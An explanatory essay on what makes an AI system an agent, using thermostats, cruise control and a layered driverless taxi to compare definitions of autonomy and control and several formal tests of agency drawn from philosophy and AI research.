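# Degrees of autonomy in AI systems: what counts as an agent, and how layers of control change the answer

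## What do agent, autonomy and control mean?

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects. People are the standard example, but AI researchers also apply the word to robots and to programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agency, the capacity that makes a system an agent, may come in degrees. Autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without outside intervention. Control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, has its own vocabulary for machines that sense and act.

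The words "agent", "autonomy" and "control" need careful definition. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a heater on and off. A cruise control measures a car's speed and moves the throttle. A driverless taxi senses its surroundings and steers, brakes and accelerates through a city. All three sense and act without help, yet few people would call all three agents. Some would exclude only the thermostat and others would count only the taxi, and it is hard to say what criterion they are using. The distinction is even harder to make because the taxi contains something very like a cruise control, and another program sets the speed it must hold.

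### The vocabulary of control

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements into commands, such as a thermostat. The system it acts on is called the plant, in this case the furnace and the house. The target value it has to reach or hold is called the set point, in this case the temperature on the dial. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a thermostat set to 55°F when it is 50°F outside. At 6 a.m. the set point rises to 65°F. The furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, shuts off, and starts again when the room has cooled slightly below it.

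The furnace changes the temperature, and the new temperature changes what the thermostat does next. This is a feedback loop: a cycle in which a sensor measures the effect of one command and the measurement shapes the next. The same chapter works out what such a loop is worth, using a cruise control. Near 65 mph, one degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. If *u* is the throttle angle, *w* the grade in per cent and *y* the speed, then

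*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

A controller without feedback takes the desired speed *r* and sets *u* = *r*/10. On the flat the car does exactly 65. On a 1% hill it does 60, an error of nearly 8%. A controller with feedback multiplies the gap between desired and measured speed by ten, so that *u* = 10(*r* − *y*), and substitution gives

*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101.

The same hill now slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour. The car stays about 0.6 mph below the target speed even on level ground, but engineers can correct for this by setting the target slightly above the speed they want. (This calculation ignores the time a car takes to respond. In a real car, reacting too strongly to the gap between target and actual speed can make the speed unstable.) The controller contains no representation of the hill and doesn't need one, because the speedometer measures the hill's effect on the car's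 speed.

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, gives the complete two-line policy of a thermostat that runs an air conditioner: if the temperature is at or above the desired value, turn the air conditioner on; otherwise, turn it off. This is an example of action selection, which means going from input to action by a fixed or learned rule, without predicting the consequences.

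A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A driver who slows down before a bend relies on one, because she expects the car to run wide otherwise. The feedback chapter compares control by current measurements alone to driving in thick fog, where only the road just ahead is visible. The cruise control above uses only current measurements, which is good enough for holding a speed.

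### A broad definition and a narrow one

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, define an agent broadly, as something that acts in an environment. The second edition of their textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as agents, along with a lamp in the chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*. It also mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as non-computational agents.

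This definition resolves the puzzle by counting the thermostat, the cruise control and the taxi all as agents. Adjectives then distinguish kinds of agent. A purposive agent has goals or preferences. An intelligent one acts suitably for its goals and circumstances, adapts when they change, learns from experience and chooses well within its limits. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of the third edition, treats even purpose as partly a modelling assumption. It may be appropriate to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive in one application and to treat a dog as part of the environment in another. On this account the thermostat has preferences, such as for a pleasant room, though it "arguably does not know these are its preferences".

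This broad definition is sensible for a textbook because one diagram of inputs and outputs then covers everything from a heater to a society. But because it also applies to a lamp, it can't help anyone decide whether the taxi differs in kind from its own cruise control.

Under a common, narrower definition, an agent acts independently, based on its own internal model of the world. This excludes the thermostat and the cruise control, at least in the simple form described above, but seems to include the taxi. Both conditions, independence and ownership of the model, are less clear than they look.

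A system is independent if nothing outside it determines what it does, but this definition leaves open what counts as outside and what counts as determining. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes a common view of living things, that self-control lets an organism act freely and independently of its external environment. The paper's own account explains agency through hierarchical structure, control and goal-directedness. Taken literally, the common view would be a poor standard for a taxi, because a taxi that didn't respond to traffic would soon crash. On a more charitable reading, the surroundings supply information and the system's own workings turn it into a choice, but a thermostat also fits that description.

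Other authors specify more exactly whose intervention limits autonomy. *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent as one that acts without human intervention, which leaves out intervention by other machines. Goodrich and colleagues quote a stricter definition of autonomy from Barber, Goel and Martin, who exclude intervention "by any other agent" in decisions about how to pursue a goal. Under that definition, a taxi's planning software may not count as autonomous if it takes its route from another program that is itself an agent. Applying the test therefore requires already knowing which parts of the taxi are agents.

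Ownership means that the model belongs to the system that acts on it. Almost every controller is based on somebody's model, but the controller may not contain that model. The figures for throttle and grade are a model of a car, but the engineer keeps that model and gives the cruise control only one multiplier. A robot vacuum cleaner is a better candidate for owning its model. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes one that learns a map of a room from random wandering. An intermediate case is a self-driving taxi that uses its manufacturer's street map to choose every turn but never corrects the map. The taxi owns the map if ownership requires only storage and use, but not if it also requires revision in the light of experience. Requiring a system to build its whole model unaided would be too strict, since people learn much of what they know about the world from teachers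 and atlases.

A system can meet either condition without the other. A thermostat runs a heater all winter without human help and has no model. A navigation app uses a detailed model of traffic to predict arrival times, but the driver controls the car.

### Why autonomy is a separate question

Many authors use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI agent. For example, a software agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its sums. An agent with many tools that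 stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The example separates the two words well, but it makes agency depend partly on how much a system can do. A program with only one tool might still weigh the effects of each use. If an agent is something that chooses actions for their expected effects, having only one tool would not make the program less of an agent.

Chai and Railton instead describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Autonomy is the capacity to exercise the other six more or less free of external control. A motion-sensitive light switch, which only gives a fixed response to a stimulus, has almost none of these capacities. The robot vacuum has them to a low degree, and current AI agents, which form and evaluate plans and sub-goals, have them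 to a higher degree.

Whether autonomy is part of agency or separate from it matters when a system has a supervisor. If autonomy is part of agency, a supervisor who can veto some of a system's actions makes it less of an agent. If the two are separate, the veto reduces the system's autonomy but may leave its agency unchanged. Soldiers under orders suggest keeping them separate, because they have given up much of their autonomy but still choose their steps for what those steps will bring about. However, a system with every choice made for it from outside has little opportunity to exercise its other capacities, and it may be unclear what crediting it with them means. Separate terms at least leave open whether a system with less autonomy is also less of an agent, while the seven-part profile partly settles that question by definition.

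Separate terms also help explain what Goodrich and colleagues call the paradox of the thermostat. A thermostat looks like a model of autonomy because it is self-sufficient and self-directed within its narrow task. They reply that it needs no human input but can produce very few interesting behaviours. A system can easily run without intervention when its task is easy, and it may still not be choosing anything.

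"Control" also has several meanings, some of which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collect in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. A military definition describes it as a commander's authority over the activities of subordinate organisations, and a management textbook as the process by which managers ensure that their people implement a strategy. In engineering, it means manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal, though one thing can be both. A machine part can therefore be a controller in the engineering sense while having little control under their definition. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature in the engineering sense, but under their definition the householder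 controls it by using the thermostat.

### A taxi in layers

Driverless taxis bring all of these terms together. Chai and Railton observe that such vehicles would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every action, and dangerous if the vehicle had to consult a human before avoiding a crash. The passenger names a destination and the vehicle forms the sub-goals. That work divides among several controllers, some of them outside the car. A simplified taxi service might have these:

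| Layer | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Ride requests, positions of the fleet | A pick-up point and a destination |
| Route planner | The destination, a street map, traffic reports | A sequence of streets |
| Manoeuvre planner | The next street, positions of nearby cars and people | A path and a speed for the next few seconds |
| Speed and steering controllers | The path and speed, the car's measured motion | Throttle, brake and steering commands |
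| Emergency brake | Distance to an obstacle, closing speed | A hard braking command, or nothing |
| Remote human assistant | Camera images, a question from the taxi | Advice or confirmation, but no steering or braking |

The chain from the dispatcher down to the speed and steering controllers follows an old pattern in robotics. *Hierarchical Control*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, illustrates it with a delivery robot. The robot's top layer holds a list of named places. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and passes them to a middle layer, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer has no access to the names. It steers toward the coordinates, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle, and reports back when the robot arrives or the steps run out. A bottom layer turns the wheels. Each layer treats the layers beneath it as a kind of virtual body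 that delivers percepts and takes commands. Lower layers run faster and don't look as far ahead. A single large reasoning engine controlling everything would be too slow to avoid obstacles.

One feedback loop can therefore contain another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes AI agents that work with people and with one another this way: each agent contains a loop of acting, sensing and adapting, and exchanges signals with larger feedback loops around it. The online essay *Feedback is central to agency* points out a complication when a car searches for a plan by simulating the road. The search is a feedback loop inside the larger loop of car and traffic. Other drivers will react to the plan it produces, so the manoeuvre planner, unlike the two-line thermostat, has to predict the effects of its own output.

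The emergency brake and the remote assistant are outside the chain. The brake acts on the same wheels as the speed controller and overrides it when their commands conflict. The assistant is a person in an office whose influence depends entirely on what the taxi's software does with their answer.

### Four powers of one layer over another

One layer can limit another by setting its target, forbidding some of its actions, replacing its actions, or changing the rules that turn its observations into commands. A subordinate layer is one that another controller can limit in any of the first three ways.

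When one layer of control sets a target, the layer below chooses how to meet it, but the number of options varies widely. A route planner given a destination across town can choose from hundreds of routes, while a speed controller given a target of 25 mph has roughly one throttle position that will work at any given moment.

Forbidding an action removes an option without choosing among the rest. If the dispatcher closes a flooded district to the whole fleet, it rules out some routes but doesn't choose any taxi's route. Chin and colleagues describe something similar among people and institutions, where one entity steers another indirectly, through constraints and incentives. The remote assistant can also have this power. Advice that the software may ignore gives the assistant no power over the taxi, but if the taxi must wait for confirmation before it crosses a solid line, the assistant can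 forbid the crossing by withholding confirmation.

The emergency brake is an example of override, in which a higher level replaces a lower level's action. Goodrich and colleagues give a domestic example, a clothes dryer that adjusts its heat to the dampness it senses until someone forces it to a fixed heat and its own adjustment no longer has any effect. A commenter in an online discussion of a temporally layered architecture writes that a higher level works through the lower one when it sets targets but acts in its place when it overrides.

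The deepest form of control is the power to change the rules a system follows. An engineer who alters the cruise control's multiplier, or sends the taxi a new manoeuvre planner overnight, may change every later command without issuing one. A system that can change parts of its own control rule while operating has runtime authority. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, models living, military, economic and other systems as stacks of layers and compares how far they delegate control down the stack. Some household thermostats blur the boundaries between these powers a little, because they learn when people are at home and adjust the desired temperature to match. The device can then set its own target, but it still pursues that target by the rule the factory gave it.

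It can be impossible to tell from behaviour alone which power is being used. Suppose a taxi drives down an empty street at 25 mph. The speed controller may have 25 as its target. A fleet rule may forbid anything faster, and the manoeuvre planner may have chosen to drive at the limit. The planner may be requesting 35 while a limiter replaces each throttle command with a weaker one. Or engineers may have rewritten the planner so that it never plans for more than 25. The passenger sees the same speed in every case. The differences show only when the restriction is removed. Without the limiter, the car speeds up at once because the planner was already requesting 35. Without the fleet rule, it speeds up only if the planner selects a higher speed. A speed controller that receives no new target keeps holding 25, and with the rewritten planner there is no restriction to remove.

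## What tests tell an agent from a mechanism?

Four well-known tests for agency give different results for a thermostat because they use different criteria. The first counts anything as an agent if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals, so a thermostat passes. A probabilistic version of this test depends on the length of a description, and the thermostat is a borderline case. A causal test depends on how a system behaves in altered circumstances, and the thermostat fails unless its designers count as part of the system. A definition drawn from biology depends on how a system holds itself together. It excludes the thermostat and would also exclude a driverless taxi.

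### Predicting a system by its goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores those details and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Most people use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

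Dennett considers any system a believer in the fullest sense of the word if we can use this strategy to predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". A thermostat is a believer by this test, because we can predict that it will turn off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He also applies the strategy to chess computers and clams, and even to apple trees and lightning.

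This test can rule things out, because a predictive strategy can fail. Dennett compares it to astrology. If horoscopes did predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems" as a matter of fact, but as far as anyone knows there are none. He concludes that belief is an objective phenomenon, although only someone who adopts the strategy can detect it. A more cautious passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), treats the choice of stance as pragmatic and leaves open whether the object really has beliefs.

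The intentional stance works on the thermostat but adds nothing, because anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can already predict it from the design stance. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a relevant "unity condition". An animal may seek food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these episodes share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks, but the goal of getting food does unify them. In the thermostat, one switch that closes below 65 degrees already accounts for every episode. Saying that the thermostat perceived a temperature below 65, wanted 65, and thought that closing the switch would help therefore unifies nothing further. The thermostat fails this stricter test, while the taxi has a good claim to pass, since it can reach the same airport by hundreds of combinations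 of streets and manoeuvres.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by a goal, from which the behaviour follows by working out which actions serve the goal best. The observer begins with even odds and then applies Bayes' rule, which shifts belief toward whichever hypothesis made the observed behaviour more probable:

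*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the candidate goals together assign to the system's actions given its inputs, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the corresponding probability for the candidate rules. In the most general version for devices, a rule that takes *ℓ* bits to write down starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. A goal stated in a few words can therefore be a more probable explanation of the system's behavior than a rule that takes pages.

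A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's shape. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, is at the other extreme. It can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a system even if it only reacts. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple.

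Orseau and colleagues experimented with a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle picks each move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations, four possible moves in each, and 4<sup>24</sup> possible rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 for an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The researchers explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon made up for the roundabout route. Following walls counted as device-like, although an onlooker might have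 said that the triangle wanted to avoid them. Random moves fitted neither description well.

The result can depend on what the observer assumes about agents. In one run, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then changed course for another. When the observer considered only agents with a single fixed goal, the device hypothesis explained the path better. Once the observer allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis explained the same path much better.

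The test's result also depends on the observer's computing power. With unlimited computing time, an observer can write a rule that contains a planner, such as "find the best move for this goal, then make it". Describing an agent as a device then never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider weights that penalise slow computations. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

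### Changing what an action leads to

All of this concerns what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm sets a price because it expects a profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

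Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it can find the cheese in two ways: by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there. The chance of success is

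0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Heading left gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should head right. Now suppose an experimenter changes the cheese's placement so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change heads left.

If *p* is the chance that the mouse goes where it intends and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of heading right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the original set-up. The sign flips when either probability crosses one half. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually landed on the wrong side, it should head left to reach cheese on the right. But lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 only reduces the advantage to 0.1, so an experimenter who tried nothing else would see no change of direction, even in a mouse that could adapt.

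Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments by pairing each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's direction, its final position and its success in finding cheese are ordinary variables, which take a new value on every trial. The mechanism variable for position is *p*, the one for success is *q*, and the one for direction is the mouse's decision rule, or policy. Moving the mouse to the left by hand once changes an ordinary variable, its position on that trial, while re-icing the floor for every trial changes a mechanism variable.

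The mouse can adapt only to changes it has a chance to learn about, so the experimenter runs many trials under one setting, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and notes which way it heads. Then the experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others constant and runs the trials again. If the mouse settles on a different rule, its policy depends on that mechanism.

Two further manipulations show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it heads, it stops responding even to changes in where the cheese is. The mouse had been adapting its choice because of what the choice would bring about, and Kenton and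 colleagues use this pattern to identify a decision.

This procedure provably identifies every decision and every goal correctly under five demanding assumptions. They include that agents choose optimally after every change and never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic mechanism. The procedure also wrongly merges a human and a robot into a single agent if they share exactly the same goal.

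### The thermostat and its designer

If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler but leaves the wiring alone, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it running as the room gets colder, so it fails the causal test. A weaker heater would not expose this failure, because feedback would keep the heater on for longer without any change in the thermostat's rule. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat to switch the other way. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

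They treat learned policies the same way. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Once engineers freeze the policy, it generally carries on as before, even if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy. The training process therefore passes the test, while the frozen policy generally fails it.

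Recommendation systems illustrate why the creation process can matter. Some researchers had proposed to stop such systems from nudging people toward extreme views by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from records of past users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, those records would differ, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. The system would therefore be adapting, through how it was created, to the ways it influences people, which someone who examined only the finished program could miss.

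However, including the creation process makes the test easier to pass. A mason who cut a stone to block the pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the mason together pass just as the thermostat and its designer do. When such a combination passes, there is an agent somewhere in the artefact's history, but the artefact itself need not be one. A more informative test asks how much must be included before the adaptation appears, and how long the adaptation takes. A taxi's route planner can find a new way round within seconds of a bridge closing, whereas a frozen policy adapts only after engineers spend weeks retraining it.

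This bears on the two objections that Kenton and colleagues raise against judging systems by the length of their descriptions. One concerns small systems, such as a thermostat that reads "cold" or "warm" and outputs "on" or "off". It has only four possible rules, so two bits can specify any of them, and no statement of a goal could be much shorter. The other is that *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal.

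The approach can partly answer both objections. For a very small system, it should give a probability near one half, which accurately reflects that the observed behaviour favours neither description. But that is little help to somebody who could simply move the cheese and watch. The rock is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because "stay where you are" is about as short as a rule can be, so the device description should be more probable, as it is for the falling stone. A long table of moves that happened by luck to play good Go would be a better counterexample.

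The two tests disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for description as an agent, but by the reasoning in *Discovering Agents* the frozen network is not one, because it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Some of the disagreement would disappear if the observer applying Bayes' rule also watched the network play under the new rules. The hypothesis that the network wants to win would then predict its moves badly and become less probable. Experiments of this kind can strengthen either test, and without them an observer cannot tell a system that pursues a goal from one that only happens to achieve it.

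### Systems that respond to words

People pass the causal test easily. Kenton and colleagues note that humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and that we can tell them so in plain language. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* applies the definition to AI systems, requiring that the system would change its policy if it were "aware" that its decisions had different effects. In the paper, this is a claim about how a system functions, not about whether it has experiences.

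This test can give different answers for a language model, depending on whether its input counts as an observation or as part of the set-up. Developers usually fix a model's internal numbers when training ends, but a sentence in its input can still change what it does next. Suppose a user tells a model operating a website that the "save" and "delete" buttons have changed places, and the model then clicks the other one. If its policy is the rule that maps everything it observes to what it does, the policy hasn't changed, because the rule already covered the user's sentence as one more observation. If the experimenter treats the sentence as part of the set-up and looks only at how the model maps web pages to clicks, the policy has changed.

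The same ambiguity affects people. A person's way of responding to news is in place before the news arrives, yet we don't conclude that people aren't agents. It would be inconsistent to draw that conclusion only about language models.

A single success still proves little. A thermostat with one extra line of code, which reversed its switch on receiving the message "the heater now cools", would handle that message perfectly. It would fail on almost any other. Stronger evidence would come from describing many different changes in wording that the builders had not anticipated, mixed with statements that have no bearing on the task. The experimenter could also borrow from the mouse, tell the system that its choice no longer has any effect, and see whether it stops responding to news about where the goal is. A system that responded appropriately across that range would be using what the words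 imply about consequences. (An experimenter could also lie. The system would then adapt to a change that had not happened, as a person would.)

Predicting a system's behavior is a weaker test of agency than checking how the system responds when the consequences of its actions change. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay written in Dennett's memory, observes that researchers already use intentional vocabulary throughout their experiments with language models. It defends the intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining how the models behave. That may well be right, but researchers can use the stance to predict a model's ordinary answers without checking how the model responds to such changes.

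### Agents that make themselves

Philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start instead with the single cell and propose three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

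Barandiaran and colleagues call one condition for agency individuality, meaning that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing the membrane that encloses it. A clock is a single thing because people assembled its parts and find the whole useful, and the same is usually true of a robot. If every agent got its identity from an observer, each observer would need another observer to give it an identity, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that at least some systems must supply their own identity.

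An agent must also be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They argue that an agent meets this condition by changing, at least some of the time, the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. A person diving off a cliff into the sea does this when she uses her leg muscles to put herself into free fall, after which gravity takes over. They reject a definition based on energy because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. They also reject statistical measures of influence because a person who falls off the cliff follows nearly the same path as the diver.

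Normativity, the remaining condition, requires the system to regulate its interaction according to its own goals or norms. A cell that fails to keep its chemistry running ceases to exist, so there is something it ought to do, independent of any observer. Planets have no such norm, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the other two conditions but don't serve any of the person's own norms. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies the kitten's need, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that uses its own metabolism to swim toward food meets all three conditions.

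By these conditions, the thermostat is clearly not an agent. Its manufacturer fixed its boundaries, a householder chose its target, and a cold room does it no harm. At most it meets the asymmetry condition, because it warms the room by switching the heater on. The taxi does little better. It may drive itself to a charger, but factories and mechanics make and repair it, and a passenger chooses its destination. Barandiaran and colleagues say that non-living systems with the right organisation could qualify, so the taxi doesn't fail simply because it isn't alive. They call that organisation "autonomous", meaning that a system produces itself and its own norms, which demands far more than operating without outside intervention. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) goes further and argues that such systems ground a distinctive kind of causation, in which goals take the place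 of equilibria.

The biological account explains better than the others why a goal belongs to the system and not to whoever built or uses it, but it is a poor guide to what a machine will do. If two taxis ran identical software and only one grew and repaired its own body, only that one could qualify as an agent under this account, yet both would behave identically in traffic. The causal test would be more useful for deciding how closely to supervise them.

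### Four choices an observer makes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They adapt the conditions of *Defining Agency* into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer makes. These four commitments make up the reference frame.

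The first question is where the agent's boundary lies. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program raises the same difficulty. One could draw its boundary around the entire neural network, including the random number generator, or around only the last few layers. That choice can change key quantities, such as which policy is best.

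Something is the source of an action when it causes the action and is not merely acted on. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball, for example, is not the source of its own collapse. Abel and colleagues rely here on a point that Kenton and colleagues had already made about their own method, that its results depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their thermometer example, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision aimed at correct readings if the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, but identifies the thermometer itself as the decision if the blueprint is left out.

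Goals are even easier to find. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. The same problem appears formally in research on inferring goals from behaviour, where a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, since it makes all actions equally good. Abel and colleagues infer that an observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

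They treat adaptation in the same way. One observer may call a fixed policy adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, while another may call it unadaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty about language models and swapped buttons is a specific case of this disagreement.

### Arbitrary, or only relative?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but their argument supports a weaker conclusion, that agency is relative to a frame. A taxi moves at 25 mph relative to the street and is stationary relative to its passenger. Both descriptions are correct, but a police officer has a reason to use the first, because speed limits exist to protect people on the street. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues say they have yet to define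 their frames rigorously or prove their claim formally. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might decide it.

Part of the dependence they find comes only from the meaning of a word, since whether a fixed policy is "adaptive" depends on which of two senses is intended. Once Kenton and colleagues specify that a policy must change when the effects of its actions change, the observer has much less room for choice. Experiments reduce that room further. The zero reward function fits the mouse's behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect the mouse to turn left when the cheese moves, and the rock does nothing different when its observers become harder to convince. The boundary and the list of variables, however, remain open to choice even after everyone has agreed on a definition.

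The number of agents in a system can depend on how we model it, but the choice of model isn't arbitrary, because some models are wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward each action will bring and an actor that acts on those estimates. A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and both are accurate. A third model looked reasonable but represented the actor as a mere mechanism, which wrongly implied that the system was not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward.

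Barandiaran and colleagues would resist even the weaker conclusion, because they require an agent to draw its own boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* requires only that there be a boundary. A cell's membrane does seem a better boundary than a surface halfway through the cell, whatever the observer's interests. But self-production settles the question only for someone who already thinks it is what matters about agents, and it doesn't help with a taxi, which doesn't produce itself under any description.

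For machines, then, we have to choose the frame to suit the purpose of the question. A passenger may want to know whether the taxi will cope if ice changes the effect of its brakes in the next few seconds. The relevant system is then the car as it stands, and its driving policy is a mechanism if it is frozen and does not anticipate such changes. A city official may want to know whether the company's taxis will stop blocking a fire station once doing so becomes expensive. That system includes the company's engineers and several weeks of retraining, so the same policy is part of an agent. The two answers are compatible, but giving either person the other's answer would mislead them.

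## Does an agent need a model of its surroundings?

Under the narrow definition of an agent, a system without an internal model of the world isn't an agent, however well it performs. A self-driving taxi can hold its lane, and even pass a parked van safely, without such a model. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain the information that a world model would hold. The proof doesn't show that the system uses this information to choose its actions.

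### Four ways to pass a parked van

Suppose a taxi travelling at 25 mph approaches a parked van. A pedestrian may be standing behind the van, where the taxi's sensors can't detect her. If the taxi takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the taxi hits her at about 17 mph. From 15 mph, it could have stopped in about 5 metres. The taxi therefore has to slow down before its sensors detect anyone.

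A reflex rule, such as "brake hard if anything in the lane is closer than 15 metres", goes straight from the current sensor reading to a command. This rule doesn't apply to the van, which isn't in the lane, so the taxi brakes too late for the pedestrian. Engineers can solve the problem by adding another reflex, "hold 15 mph beside a parked van". The taxi still predicts nothing, because the engineers predicted the danger when they wrote the rule.

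A rule with memory can also use earlier readings. If the sensors detected a child walking behind the van three seconds ago and haven't detected her coming out, the rule can slow the taxi further. A fixed rule still turns the stored readings into a command. The design comes closer to a world model if it uses the child's walking speed to estimate where she is now, but it still doesn't predict how she would respond to the taxi.

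A planner simulates what would happen if it held its speed, slowed or stopped, and compares the results. A learned policy may not simulate outcomes at all. If engineers train a neural network on recordings of human drivers, who slow down near vans, the network will slow down too, even though nobody wrote a rule about vans or built in a model. The network's internal numbers may encode a lot about how pedestrians behave, or only a correlation between large white shapes and gentle braking.

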